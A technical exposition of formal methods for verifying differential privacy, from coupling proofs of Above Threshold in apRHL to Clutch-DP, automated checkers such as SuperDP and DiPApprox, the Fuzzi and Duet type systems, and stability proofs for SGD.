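Specialized logics need specialized tools, which are hard to build and often awkward to use. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) offers a way to use ordinary tools instead. Its method transforms a randomized program into a program without randomness, called a self-product, which simulates two runs of the original side by side.

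The self-product has two copies of every variable and performs each deterministic step on both. Where the original program draws Laplace noise, the self-product calls a procedure that assigns the same arbitrary value to both copies of the result. The procedure also adds the privacy loss from making the copies equal to a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof.

The clipped sum is easiest to treat this way if the lists have the same length, so let the absent person's entry be 0. The lists are then [200, 700, 5000] and [200, 700, 0], and the self-product is:

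```
s1 ← 0; s2 ← 0; i ← 0
while i < length(a1) do
    s1 ← s1 + min(a1[i], 1000)
    s2 ← s2 + min(a2[i], 1000)
    i ← i + 1
x1 and x2 ← the same arbitrary value
cost ← cost + |s1 − s2| / 1000
```

The original program is private with $\varepsilon=1$ if this one satisfies an ordinary Hoare triple. The precondition is that the lists are adjacent and `cost` is 0, and the postcondition is that `x1 = x2` and `cost` is at most 1. Here the sums end at 1,900 and 900, so the final cost is 1. Existing verification software can check the triple even if it doesn't support probability.

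Barthe and colleagues prove that this method can verify any program that the core rules of apRHL can verify. However, it cannot reason about probabilities inside the proof. The procedure that replaces the Laplace mechanism has the mechanism's privacy built in, so the method assumes this privacy guarantee, whereas CertiPriv proves it. The method also cannot directly verify the network algorithm, whose random choices do not come from a standard mechanism.

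## Proofs that adding up privacy costs cannot give

Above Threshold is an algorithm that goes through a list of numerical queries about a dataset and reports the first one whose answer exceeds a threshold. A hospital could use it to find the first week with more than 100 cases of a disease. It is the core of the Sparse Vector technique, which finds the first $k$ such queries by running Above Threshold $k$ times. Suppose there are $n$ queries, each with sensitivity 1, and a public threshold $t$. The program is:

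```
T ← Lap(t, 2/ε)
r ← n + 1
i ← 1
while i ≤ n do
    S ← Lap(q[i](d), 4/ε)
    if T ≤ S and r = n + 1 then r ← i
    i ← i + 1
return r
```

Sequential composition gives a poor bound for this program. Each noisy answer $S$ has a privacy loss of $\varepsilon/4$, so the total for $n$ queries is $n\varepsilon/4$, or 250 for a thousand queries at $\varepsilon=1$. That bound would hold even if the program published all thousand noisy answers, but it publishes only one index. Its true privacy loss is at most $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of queries.

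Pen-and-paper proofs of this fact manipulate probabilities in ad hoc ways and are easy to get wrong. Barthe and colleagues had long believed that methods based on liftings could not handle such algorithms. In 2016 they found that a few new rules were enough, and named the extended logic apRHL⁺.

### Choosing how far apart the samples are

The Laplace rule of apRHL makes the samples in the two runs equal. A more general rule makes them differ by any whole number $k$ that the prover chooses:

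$$\vdash x\xleftarrow{\$}\mathrm{Lap}(e_1,b)\sim_{(k'/b,\,0)}x\xleftarrow{\$}\mathrm{Lap}(e_2,b):\;\lvert k+e_1\langle1\rangle-e_2\langle2\rangle\rvert\le k'\Longrightarrow x\langle1\rangle+k=x\langle2\rangle .$$

The noise is the sample minus its centre, so $k+e_1\langle1\rangle-e_2\langle2\rangle$ is the noise in run 2 minus the noise in run 1. The rule's privacy cost is $1/b$ for each unit of that difference. Setting $k=0$ gives back the old rule. The prover can also give both runs the same noise, which has no privacy cost and leaves the samples as far apart as their centres.

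To prove that Above Threshold is private, fix an index $i$ and suppose that run 1 returns it. The following coupling makes run 2 return $i$ as well:

1. Shift the threshold, so that $T\langle2\rangle=T\langle1\rangle+1$. The noise differs by one unit at scale $2/\varepsilon$, which costs $\varepsilon/2$.
2. Use identical noise for every query before $i$, at no cost. The true answers differ by at most 1, so $S\langle2\rangle\le S\langle1\rangle+1$. Run 1 stayed below its threshold on these queries, so $S\langle2\rangle\le S\langle1\rangle+1<T\langle1\rangle+1=T\langle2\rangle$, and run 2 stays below too.
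3. Shift the answer to query $i$, so that $S\langle2\rangle=S\langle1\rangle+1$. Run 1 reached its threshold here, so $T\langle2\rangle=T\langle1\rangle+1\le S\langle1\rangle+1=S\langle2\rangle$, and run 2 reaches its own. The noise may have to differ by two units, one for the shift and one to make up for a difference in the true answers. At scale $4/\varepsilon$ this costs at most $2\cdot\varepsilon/4=\varepsilon/2$.
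4. Use identical noise for the remaining queries, which can no longer change $r$.

The total is $\varepsilon$, and $n$ does not appear in it. In the example below, $t=100$ and run 1 returns 3.

| Draw | True value, run 1 / run 2 | Noise, run 1 / run 2 | Noisy value, run 1 / run 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 100 / 100 | +1 / +2 | 101 / 102 | $\varepsilon/2$ |
| Query 1 | 97 / 98 | +3 / +3 | 100 / 101 | 0 |
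| Query 2 | 99 / 98 | −2 / −2 | 97 / 96 | 0 |
| Query 3 | 102 / 101 | +1 / +3 | 103 / 104 | $\varepsilon/2$ |

If both runs had a noisy threshold of 101, run 2 would have stopped at query 1. The $\varepsilon/2$ used on the threshold therefore provides a margin of one that covers every earlier query at once, rather than protecting the threshold itself, which is public.

### Pointwise equality

This coupling depends on $i$, but nobody knows before a run which query will be the decisive one. A single coupling for all outcomes would have to shift every answer, at up to $\varepsilon/2$ each. Pointwise equality is a rule that avoids this by letting the prover use a different coupling for each possible output. Instead of proving $r\langle1\rangle=r\langle2\rangle$ directly, the prover shows for every $i$ that

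$$\vdash c\sim_{(\varepsilon,\delta_i)}c:\Phi\Longrightarrow(r\langle1\rangle=i\Rightarrow r\langle2\rangle=i),$$

where the $\delta_i$ add up to at most $\delta$. For a given $i$, the coupling may pair unequal outputs such as 4 and 9, as long as it never pairs $i$ in run 1 with something else in run 2.

Each of these judgments gives an inequality about one output, $\Pr[M(D)=i]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')=i]+\delta_i$. Adding the inequalities for all $i$ in a set $S$ gives the inequality that defines differential privacy. The $\delta_i$ add up, but $\varepsilon$ stays the same because every inequality has the same factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. For Above Threshold, every $\delta_i$ is zero.

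The method even works for programs whose individual steps are not private. One way to implement the exponential mechanism is to add one-sided noise, which is never negative, to each item's score and return the item with the highest total. Adding this noise to a score is not $\varepsilon$-differentially private for any $\varepsilon$, because a noisy score of 5 is possible if the true score is 5 but impossible if it is 6. The composition theorem therefore has no privacy costs to add up. The coupling proof fixes a winning item $i$, makes its noisy score 1 higher in run 2 than in run 1, and uses identical noise for all the other items. With noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$, the privacy cost of this shift, and so of the whole program, is at most $\varepsilon$. Barthe and colleagues checked this proof and the one for Above Threshold in an experimental version of EasyCrypt.

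### A variant that leaks

Another version of Above Threshold returns the noisy answer $S$ that reached the threshold. Researchers thought it was private until others found errors in the proof. The coupling argument fails because releasing $S$ requires $S\langle1\rangle=S\langle2\rangle$ at the decisive query, but step 3 sets $S\langle2\rangle=S\langle1\rangle+1$. Making the two answers equal instead would not help, because $S\langle2\rangle$ could then fall below the shifted threshold.

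A short calculation confirms the leak, at least if the program returns the index along with the value. Suppose the first $n-1$ true answers are all 0 in one dataset and all 1 in an adjacent one, and the last answer is the same in both. For the program to return index $n$ and a value of at most 0, the noisy threshold must be at most 0 and every earlier noisy answer must lie below it. A Laplace sample centred on 0 is $e^{\varepsilon/4}$ times as likely to fall below such a threshold as one centred on 1. The $n-1$ samples are independent, so this outcome is $e^{(n-1)\varepsilon/4}$ times as likely on the first dataset. For 1,001 queries and $\varepsilon=1$, the privacy loss is at least 250, so the large total from composition is close to the true loss for this variant.

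Drawing fresh noise for the released answer after the loop ends fixes this. If that noise has scale $1/\varepsilon$, it adds $\varepsilon$ to the privacy bound, and the program is $2\varepsilon$-differentially private.

### Queries that depend on earlier answers

Analysts usually choose their next query after seeing the last result. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (Barthe, Fong and colleagues, 2016) extends apRHL to this case with rules for an adversary, a procedure that sees the results so far and picks the next query. It also adds a loop rule for advanced composition and rules for algorithms that are private only when their noise stays within certain limits.

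Their main example needs all of these additions. It reports up to $M$ queries whose answers lie between two thresholds, $a$ and $b$, and it adds noise to the thresholds only once. A bad draw can move the two noisy thresholds towards each other until the interval is too narrow for the coupling to work. The theorem therefore requires the interval to be wide at the start, and $\delta$ covers the remaining risk. The requirement is

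$$b-a\;\ge\;\frac{6}{\varepsilon'}\ln\frac{4}{\varepsilon'}+\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},\qquad \varepsilon'=\frac{\varepsilon}{4\sqrt{2M\ln(2/\delta)}} .$$

For $\varepsilon=0.9$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and $M=10$, the thresholds must be about 2,400 apart. That spacing is fine for counts in the hundreds of thousands but too coarse to be useful for counts from a hospital ward. The proof, which EasyCrypt checked, establishes privacy but not that the answers are useful.

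### Privacy budget as a resource

Libraries such as OpenDP and Google's differential privacy library pass functions to other functions, keep hidden state, and track at run time how much of a privacy budget is left. The simple language of apRHL has none of these features. Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) developed Clutch-DP, a relational logic for such programs, in *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic (Extended Version)*.

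In apRHL the privacy cost is separate from the assertions about memory. Self-products put it in a variable that assertions can refer to, and Barthe and colleagues pointed out that this makes reasoning about the budget more flexible. Clutch-DP goes further by treating the budget as a resource, represented by privacy credits. It is a separation logic, so its assertions can express ownership of these credits just as they can express ownership of a location in memory. A function is private if a prover who starts with adjacent datasets and credits worth $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ can show that the two runs return equal results.

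The prover can split credits for $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ into credits for $\varepsilon_1$ and credits for $\varepsilon_2$, and join them again. The prover can also spend some on a noise draw and store the rest in an invariant for later. With credits for $\delta=1$, the prover can prove anything, because every program is $(\varepsilon,1)$-differentially private.

A proof can also get credits back, by means of a rule based on the "choice couplings" that Albarghouthi and Hsu introduced in 2017. Suppose two Laplace samples $z$ and $z'$, with scale $b$, have centres at most 1 apart, and let $T$ be a whole number. The prover puts up credits worth $2/b$, and one of two things happens:

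- $z\ge T$ and $z'\ge T+1$, and the credits are gone.
- $z<T$ and $z'<T+1$, and the prover gets all the credits back.

The rule combines two couplings. When $z\ge T$, the prover uses one that shifts the sample by 1, at a privacy cost of up to $2/b$. When $z<T$, the prover uses one with identical noise, at a privacy cost of 0. Switching between couplings like this is normally unsound, because both might map to the same outcomes of run 2. It is sound here because the first maps only to values of at least $T+1$ and the second only to values below $T+1$. The combined privacy cost is therefore the larger of the two, not their sum.

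This rule gives a proof of Above Threshold in which queries arrive one at a time. The prover splits the credits for $\varepsilon$ in half and uses one half to make the noisy thresholds differ by 1. The other half becomes a token that a caller must hold to ask a query. Each query uses the token's $\varepsilon/2$ in the choice rule. The caller gets the token back, and may ask again, only if the answer is "below". After an "above", the program still accepts queries, but the theorem no longer covers them.

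Proofs about other programs can use this specification without referring to the algorithm's code. Haselwarter and colleagues used it to verify Sparse Vector, where $N$ reports of "above" have a total privacy loss of $N\varepsilon$. They also used it to verify a program that averages a dataset with a total privacy loss of $3\varepsilon$. The program first uses Above Threshold to find a clipping limit beyond which the sum stops growing, then releases a noisy clipped sum and a noisy count.

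### Privacy filters and caches

A privacy filter is a function that takes a computation and its stated privacy cost, and compares the cost with a stored balance of the remaining budget. If the balance is sufficient, the filter subtracts the cost and runs the computation. Otherwise it refuses. Haselwarter and colleagues write that no earlier system could verify an implementation of one. Verification is difficult because the total cost depends on choices made during the run, whereas the cost in an apRHL judgment is fixed in advance. The proof in Clutch-DP is short. Its invariant is that the program's stored balance always equals the number of credits the filter holds, so whenever the check succeeds there are enough credits for the computation.

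For example, suppose an analyst wants to know how many records meet each of 100 conditions. A rough count has a privacy cost of 0.01. A precise count has a privacy cost of 0.1, and the analyst wants one only when the rough count is large. A bound fixed in advance has to allow for 100 precise counts as well as the 100 rough ones, so it is 11. If only ten rough counts are large, the actual total is 2. With a filter, the analyst can set a budget of 2 and prove that the program never exceeds it. The proof still requires each computation to be as private as its stated cost implies, because a filter given a false cost will subtract the wrong amount from the budget.

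The third verified component is a cache, which stores noisy answers and returns the stored answer when a query repeats. Repeating a query adds no privacy cost, so the total privacy cost of a list of queries is $k\varepsilon$, where $k$ is the number of different queries in the list.

The proof assistant Rocq has checked all these proofs, along with the soundness of Clutch-DP's own rules. Checking the rules is worthwhile. EasyCrypt's users have to trust its built-in rules for apRHL, and Haselwarter and colleagues found an error in the one for Laplace sampling. A user had already relied on the faulty rule by accident in a proof about Report Noisy Max, an algorithm that returns the query with the highest noisy answer. Report Noisy Max is still private, and this has been proved in Clutch-DP.

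These theorems are about programs in RandML, a small language with higher-order functions and mutable memory, not the Python or C++ code of the libraries that inspired them. The proofs assume that RandML's built-in command for discrete Laplace noise samples correctly. The logic also does not prove that programs terminate, so the prover has to do that separately. If a program might run forever on one dataset and not on another, an observer could learn something from the wait.

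The gaps are larger for machine learning. Clutch-DP has no rules for Gaussian noise, the privacy gained by randomly sampling batches, or Rényi differential privacy, and DP-SGD needs all three. It also lacks advanced composition, which the extended apRHL has. Haselwarter and colleagues expect that Gaussian noise could be added to the language without invalidating the existing rules, but proofs about it would need new rules.

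### When no proof turns up

If an attempt to derive a privacy judgment fails, the program may not be private, the rules may be too weak, or the prover may have missed the right coupling. A better logic can rule out the second explanation. In 2025, Avanzini, Barthe, Davoli and Grégoire published eRHL, an expectation-based relational Hoare logic whose assertions are numbers instead of true-or-false statements. Its judgments bound expected values, so a proof does not have to keep the two runs synchronized draw by draw. The logic is complete for differential privacy, meaning that a derivation exists for every private program that terminates with probability 1.

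Someone still has to find such a proof. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is private, even if the program's only randomness is fair coin flips. Automated tools therefore either restrict the programs they accept or sometimes give no answer.

LightDP, from 2017, has the programmer annotate variables with how far apart they can be in the two runs, and a solver checks the rest. It can verify a version of Sparse Vector in which all the queries are known at the start. Its successor, CheckDP, needs no annotations and instead searches for an alignment, which is a way to change run 1's noise so that run 2 produces the same output, like the shifts of 1 and 2 in the proof above. If a candidate alignment fails on some pair of inputs, CheckDP tries to repair it. If the repair fails, CheckDP passes the inputs to a program that computes exact probabilities, to confirm that they violate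 the privacy claim. CheckDP accepts only Laplace noise.

SuperDP, by contrast, looks only for violations. Chatterjee, Kafshdar Goharshady and Źikelić (2026), in *SuperDP*, prove that a program violates $\varepsilon$-differential privacy exactly when some adjacent inputs and some non-negative function $f$ of the output satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_1[f]>e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_2[f],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ are the expected values in the two runs. Randomized response is a simple example. A student answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 1/2, and otherwise gives a random answer. Let $f$ be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Its expected value is 0.75 if the truth is "yes" and 0.25 if it is "no". The ratio is 3, so the program violates every claim with $\varepsilon<\ln3\approx1.10$. SuperDP searches for $f$ among polynomials, together with provable bounds on the two expected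 values. If it finds nothing, it reports "Unknown".

Chatterjee and colleagues compared SuperDP with CheckDP and StatDP, the statistical tester that Ding and colleagues built, on 15 programs with a limit of five minutes each. For six of these programs, the table gives the largest $\varepsilon$ that each tool reported refuting. A correct answer must be below the true value, which is in the second column.

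| Program | True $\varepsilon$ | SuperDP | CheckDP | StatDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSum | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sparse Vector | 1 | timed out | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Randomized response | 1.10 | 1 | over 15 | 1 |
| Geometric noise | 0.69 | 0.6 | failed | 1.3 |
| Random element of a list | none | over 15 | over 15 | failed |
| Gaussian noise | none | over 15 | not supported | timed out |

SuperDP did at least as well as the others on 13 of the 15 programs, usually within three seconds. It timed out on Sparse Vector and on a program that picks the highest noisy answer, because polynomials poorly describe the effect of branching on a noisy comparison.

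CheckDP's result for randomized response is wrong, which Chatterjee and colleagues attribute to a bug in how CheckDP confirms violations. They believe that CheckDP rejects every value of $\varepsilon$ because no alignment exists for this program. But randomized response is private, so CheckDP appears to have reported a missing proof as a violation. Chatterjee and colleagues had also rewritten the coin flips as Laplace draws so that CheckDP would accept the program. StatDP's result for geometric noise is wrong because StatDP relies on random samples, which are sometimes misleading.

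SuperDP tests only pure differential privacy, and the programs in the last two rows both need a positive $\delta$. Refuting pure privacy for a program with Gaussian noise is therefore no evidence against the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee its designers claim.

The tool DiPApprox handles Gaussian noise with positive $\delta$. Bhusal, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions*, designed it for programs without loops whose inputs and outputs come from finite sets. It writes the probability of each output as nested integrals and computes upper and lower bounds on them, which it uses to bracket the smallest $\delta$ for which the program is private at the given $\varepsilon$. It returns "DP" if the claimed $\delta$ lies above the bracket, "Not_DP" if it lies below, and "Unknown" if it falls inside, in which case the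 tool can try again with more precision. In principle, enough precision settles every case except a finite set of values of $\delta$, where the privacy inequality holds with equality.

In practice the programs have to be small. Bhusal and colleagues tested DiPApprox on Sparse Vector with Gaussian noise, using queries whose answers were all 0 or 1. With five queries, it verified all pairs of inputs in 77 seconds. With 25, it took over seven minutes to check one pair and ran out of memory checking all pairs. For the program that returns the highest noisy answer, DiPApprox took about five minutes with four queries and exceeded the ten-minute limit with five, even for one pair. It found violations much faster, rejecting two leaky variants of Sparse Vector with six queries in about two seconds or less. Each of these results covers one list length and one choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, whereas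 the coupling proof of Above Threshold covers every list length and every positive $\varepsilon$.

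## Learning algorithms verified through sensitivity

Above Threshold is a short program whose privacy proof depends on an ingenious coupling. Learning algorithms are longer, but most of their lines need only a bound on how far apart each variable can be in the two runs, as in the proof for the clipped sum. Zhang, Roth and colleagues (2019) observed in *Fuzzi* that many large privacy proofs require expert knowledge only for a few small subroutines. Their programming language, Fuzzi, automates the rest of the proof, which tracks sensitivities from line to line and adds up privacy costs.

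### Distances as types

Fuzzi's checker works through a program while maintaining a typing context, which lists a sensitivity for every variable. Here sensitivity means the greatest distance between the variable's values in the two runs. For example, the context $x:_1\mathrm{int},\;y:_2\mathrm{real}$ means

$$\lvert x\langle1\rangle-x\langle2\rangle\rvert\le1\;\wedge\;\lvert y\langle1\rangle-y\langle2\rangle\rvert\le2 .$$

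This is an ordinary apRHL assertion. The checker's conclusions have the form $\{\Gamma\}\;c\;\{\Gamma',(\varepsilon,\delta)\}$, which is another way of writing the apRHL judgment $\vdash c\sim_{(\varepsilon,\delta)}c:\Gamma\Longrightarrow\Gamma'$. Zhang and colleagues proved the checker's rules for commands as lemmas in apRHL, so users can combine its automatic steps with handwritten proofs.

With the context above, $x+y$ has sensitivity 3 and $5x$ has sensitivity 5. The product $xy$ has infinite sensitivity because how much it can change depends on the values of $x$ and $y$ as well as on their distances. Adding Laplace noise of scale $b$ to a value with sensitivity $s$ adds $s/b$ to the privacy loss bound, as in apRHL, and the noisy result has sensitivity 0. Conditionals and loops may test only values with sensitivity 0, so the two runs follow the same control path.

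The distance between two arrays depends on whether they are treated as vectors or as bags. The distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries. A dataset is a "bag", in which order does not matter, and the distance between two bags is the number of records one would have to add or remove to turn one into the other. The arrays [1, 2, 5] and [1, 3, 4] are 2 apart as vectors but 4 apart as bags, because turning the first bag into the second means removing 2 and 5 and adding 3 and 4.

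These rules are too crude for most learning algorithms. For instance, the bags [1, 100, 2] and [1, 2, 100] are at distance 0, but their second entries differ by 98. The checker therefore assigns infinite sensitivity to any single entry that a program reads from a private bag.

### Building blocks with hand-written proofs

Fuzzi gets around this with extensions. An extension is a reusable piece of code with its own typing rule, which an expert has proved correct using apRHL. Four of them do most of the work in the learning experiments:

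- Bag map applies the same computation to every record. One extra record in the input produces one extra result in the output, so the sensitivity stays the same.
- Bag sum clips every number to lie between $-B$ and $B$ and adds them up. If the bag has sensitivity $s$, the sum has sensitivity $sB$.
- Partition sorts records into smaller bags and preserves sensitivity, because each record lands in at most one of them. The programmer has to fix the number of bags in advance, since otherwise a single unusual record could create many new ones.
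- Advanced composition repeats a command $n$ times and applies the theorem of that name to the total cost.

Bag map is sound only if each result depends on no private data other than its own record. The checker can test this with sensitivities alone. It gives the record sensitivity 0 and all other private variables infinite sensitivity, then checks the computation. If the result still has sensitivity 0, the other private variables cannot have influenced it.

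The expert's proof covers every use of the bag sum extension, so programmers don't need to split loops or find invariants, both of which the earlier derivation of the clipped sum required.

### Private logistic regression, line by line

Zhang and colleagues used Fuzzi to train a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits. Each record consists of 784 pixels and a label, and the unit of privacy is one image, under add/remove adjacency. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With variables renamed and some bookkeeping left out, the program is:

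```
size ← Lap(length(db), 10)
repeat 100 times, using advanced composition:
    rows ← bag map over db: put a 1 in front of the pixels
    grads ← bag map over rows: compute the gradient at w
    for j = 0 to 784:
        column ← bag map over grads: take entry j
        total ← bag sum of column, clipped at 1
        total ← Lap(total, 5000)
        w[j] ← w[j] + 0.1 * (total / size - 0.2 * w[j])
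    reset rows, grads and column to empty
```

The checker starts with sensitivity 1 for `db` and 0 for the weights `w`, which start at random values unrelated to the data.

| Line | Sensitivity of the result | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| `size ← Lap(...)` | 0 | 1/10 |
| `rows ← ...` | 1 | 0 |
| `grads ← ...` | 1 | 0 |
| `column ← ...` | 1 | 0 |
| `total ← bag sum ...` | 1 | 0 |
| `total ← Lap(...)` | 0 | 1/5000 |
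| `w[j] ← ...` | 0 | 0 |
| `reset ...` | 0 | 0 |

Adding or removing an image changes the number of images by 1, so even the size of the dataset is private, and the program has to use some of its privacy budget to get a noisy version of it. Inside the loop, an extra image adds one row, one gradient and one entry in each column. Clipping limits the absolute value of that entry to 1, so each column's sum has sensitivity 1.

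The weight update uses only the noisy totals, the noisy size and the old weights, all of which have sensitivity 0. Both runs therefore begin the next pass with the same weights and compute the same gradients for the images they share. The privacy argument does not depend on the formula for the gradient.

The last line is there for the checker, because the advanced composition rule requires the same typing context before and after each pass. Private data left in `rows` or `grads` would make the proof fail.

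### Correct sensitivities, loose total

In the 2019 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained this model on 11,665 images for 100 passes. It classified 84% of 1,000 test images correctly. They compared this with 88% for a non-private logistic regression from a 1998 paper, but that figure appears to be for all ten digits, a harder task. The noise is substantial, typically shifting each entry of the average gradient by about 0.43, when no entry can exceed 1.

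The checker's bound was $\varepsilon=11.02$ at $\delta=10^{-6}$, which is a weak guarantee. An attack consistent with this bound could wrongly flag only one in 61,000 absent images and miss only one in 61,000 present images. Zhang and colleagues contrasted their result with the $\varepsilon$ of 2.55 at $\delta=10^{-5}$ that Abadi and colleagues obtained on MNIST using the moments accountant, which tracks moments of the privacy loss. The comparison is only rough because Abadi and colleagues trained a neural network on all ten digits.

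The sensitivities are comparable to those from a careful manual analysis. The total is loose because of how the program adds up its costs. Each pass releases 785 noisy sums at a cost of 1/5000 each, and the inner loop simply adds these costs to get 0.157. Advanced composition over 100 passes then gives

$$0.157\sqrt{200\ln 10^{6}}+100\cdot0.157\,(e^{0.157}-1)\approx10.92,$$

and the noisy size brings the total to 11.02. Applying the same theorem to all 78,500 sums at once gives about 0.30, or 0.40 with the noisy size. The noise and the value of $\delta$ are the same in both calculations, so the program was far more private than its certificate implied.

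Zhang and colleagues also tested Fuzzi on three other kinds of learning algorithm.

| Algorithm | Private data | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 11,665 digits | 11.02 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.84 |
| Teacher ensemble | digits, in five parts | 20.0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Naive Bayes | 4,500 emails | 7.70 | 0 | 0.69 |
| K-means | 147 iris flowers | 21.0 | 0 | 0.69 (median) |

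The teacher ensemble trains five models without noise, each on its own part of the data. One image can affect only one model, so bag map shows that the collection of models has sensitivity 1. The program then uses noisy averages of the models' scores to label 100 new images. The privacy guarantee covers those labels, but it would no longer hold if the five models were published. With only five scores to average, the noise had to be small, which made $\varepsilon$ large.

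The naive Bayes program is a spam filter that estimates 115 probabilities from noisy counts of words and labels. A non-private version had an accuracy of 0.72. The k-means program sorts flowers into three groups by repeatedly assigning each flower to the nearest group centre and recomputing the centres from noisy sums and counts. The dataset is small, so each flower has a large effect on the centres, and hiding that effect takes more noise relative to the result. Zhang and colleagues chose less noise and accepted a higher $\varepsilon$.

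Fuzzi's certificates depend on proofs that are mostly on paper, though Zhang and colleagues formalized some parts in Coq. The checker is a Haskell program, and no proof covers its code.

### Separating sensitivity from privacy cost

*DUET* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2019) presents a language that can use better composition rules. Duet builds on Fuzz, a 2010 language by Reed and Pierce that measures sensitivity by counting how often a program uses each variable. The expression $x+x$ uses $x$ twice, so it has sensitivity 2. Type systems that keep such counts are called linear.

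Fuzz treats privacy as a form of sensitivity. If a function is $\varepsilon$-differentially private for inputs at distance 1, it is $2\varepsilon$-differentially private for inputs at distance 2, so applying it to $x+x$ doubles $\varepsilon$. Under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP, $\delta$ doesn't scale linearly, and the standard bound at distance 2 is $(2\varepsilon,\,2e^{\varepsilon}\delta)$. Calibrating the Gaussian mechanism directly to sensitivity 2 takes less noise than relying on this bound.

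Duet therefore has two languages. The sensitivity language scales distances as Fuzz does. The privacy language can add privacy losses but cannot scale them, and its functions accept only arguments with sensitivity 1. Noise mechanisms connect the two. To use the Gaussian mechanism, the programmer declares a maximum sensitivity, and the checker verifies that the computation's sensitivity does not exceed it. With a declared maximum of 1, for example, the checker rejects $x+x$.

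Because Duet tracks sensitivity separately from privacy, switching to another definition of privacy changes only the noise mechanisms and the rules for combining privacy losses. Duet supports pure DP, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP, RDP and two related definitions, including zero-concentrated DP (zCDP). In zCDP, a single number, $\rho=\Delta_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$, measures the privacy loss of a Gaussian release. These losses add up across releases, and a total of $\rho$ converts to $(\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)},\;\delta)$-DP.

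Near and colleagues applied Duet to gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at each of $k$ steps. If each step is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP, Duet derives a total of

$$\bigl(2\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')},\;\;k\delta+\delta'\bigr),$$

which matches an earlier proof by hand. The underlying theorem requires the first number to be below 1. If each step instead has a zCDP cost of $\rho$, the total is $k\rho$. For the earlier example of a hundred Gaussian releases with $\sigma=20$, that is 0.125, which converts to $\varepsilon\approx2.52$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. RDP gave about the same. For a version that uses a random batch of $b$ out of $m$ examples at each step, Duet derives

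$$\bigl(4\tfrac{b}{m}\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')},\;\;\tfrac{b}{m}k\delta+\delta'\bigr).$$

The checker took about half a millisecond for each of these programs.

Duet also handles neural networks by clipping each example's gradient, and it can choose a clipping scale by running Above Threshold on a list of candidates. Near and colleagues describe Duet's low-level mechanisms as "opaque and trusted". Its guarantees therefore rely on the assumption that Above Threshold is private, which apRHL⁺ can prove.

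One of Duet's trusted rules appears to be wrong by a factor of 2. Duet uses replace-one adjacency, so the number of examples $m$ is public and needs no noise. Its rules assign a sensitivity of $1/m$ to the average of $m$ gradients, each clipped to length 1. But replacing one example can change its clipped gradient from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$, which moves the average by $2/m$. If the rule is wrong, the noise at each step is half what it should be, and the true zCDP parameter can be four times the reported one. A type checker cannot catch such an error because it assumes the gradient rule's sensitivity is correct.

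### Stability without noise

Researchers also study the sensitivity of learning algorithms for a reason unrelated to privacy. If replacing one training example barely affects a model's predictions, the model should do about as well on new examples as on its training data. An algorithm $A$ is $\gamma$-uniformly stable if, for all training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and for every example $z$,

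$$\lvert\bar\ell_S(z)-\bar\ell_{S'}(z)\rvert\le\gamma ,$$

where $\bar\ell_S(z)$ is the loss, or error, on $z$ of the model with parameters $w$ that $A$ learns from $S$, averaged over $A$'s random choices.

*Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2018) verifies a 2016 theorem by Hardt and colleagues that ordinary SGD is uniformly stable. Each step $t$ uses one random example out of $n$, with step size $\alpha_t$ and no clipping or noise. The proof uses EpRHL, a relational logic whose judgments bound the average distance between two runs of a program under a coupling.

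The coupling makes both runs pick the same index at every step. There are then two cases:

- With probability $1/n$, the runs pick the position where their datasets differ. Each run moves its parameters by at most $\alpha_tL$, where $L$ is the greatest possible length of a gradient, so the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$.
- Otherwise both runs use the same example, and the distance does not grow.

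The average distance therefore grows by at most $2\alpha_tL/n$ per step. A distance of $d$ between the parameters changes the loss by at most $Ld$, so after $T$ steps

$$\gamma=\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_t .$$

The second case requires the loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped, in the parameters. The loss must also be $\beta$-smooth, which means that moving the parameters by $d$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta d$, and each step size must be at most $2/\beta$. For example, the loss $w^2/2$ has $\beta=1$, and a step of size $\alpha$ replaces $w$ by $(1-\alpha)w$. This brings two starting points closer together if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 2 but drives them apart if $\alpha$ is larger than 2.

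For non-convex losses, the proof divides training into two stages. It bounds the probability that SGD picks the differing example in the early stage, then bounds the growth in distance during the later stage, when step sizes are small. Barthe and colleagues checked their main examples in EasyCrypt.

Uniform stability does not imply differential privacy. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, starting at 0, and loss $(w-z)^2/2$. One dataset consists of 10,000 zeros, and the other has a single 1 in place of a zero. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01, $w$ stays between 0 and 1, where $L=1$, so the theorem gives $\gamma=0.02$.

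On the first dataset, $w$ never leaves 0. On the second, it moves away from 0 as soon as SGD picks the 1, and later steps shrink it without ever returning it to exactly 0. SGD picks the 1 at some point with probability

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Bigr)^{10{,}000}\approx0.63 .$$

The probability that $w$ is not 0 is therefore 0.63 on one dataset and 0 on the other. Multiplying 0 by $e^{\varepsilon}$ gives 0 for every finite $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.63. The change in $w$ is usually small, but an observer who sees the exact value can still detect it.

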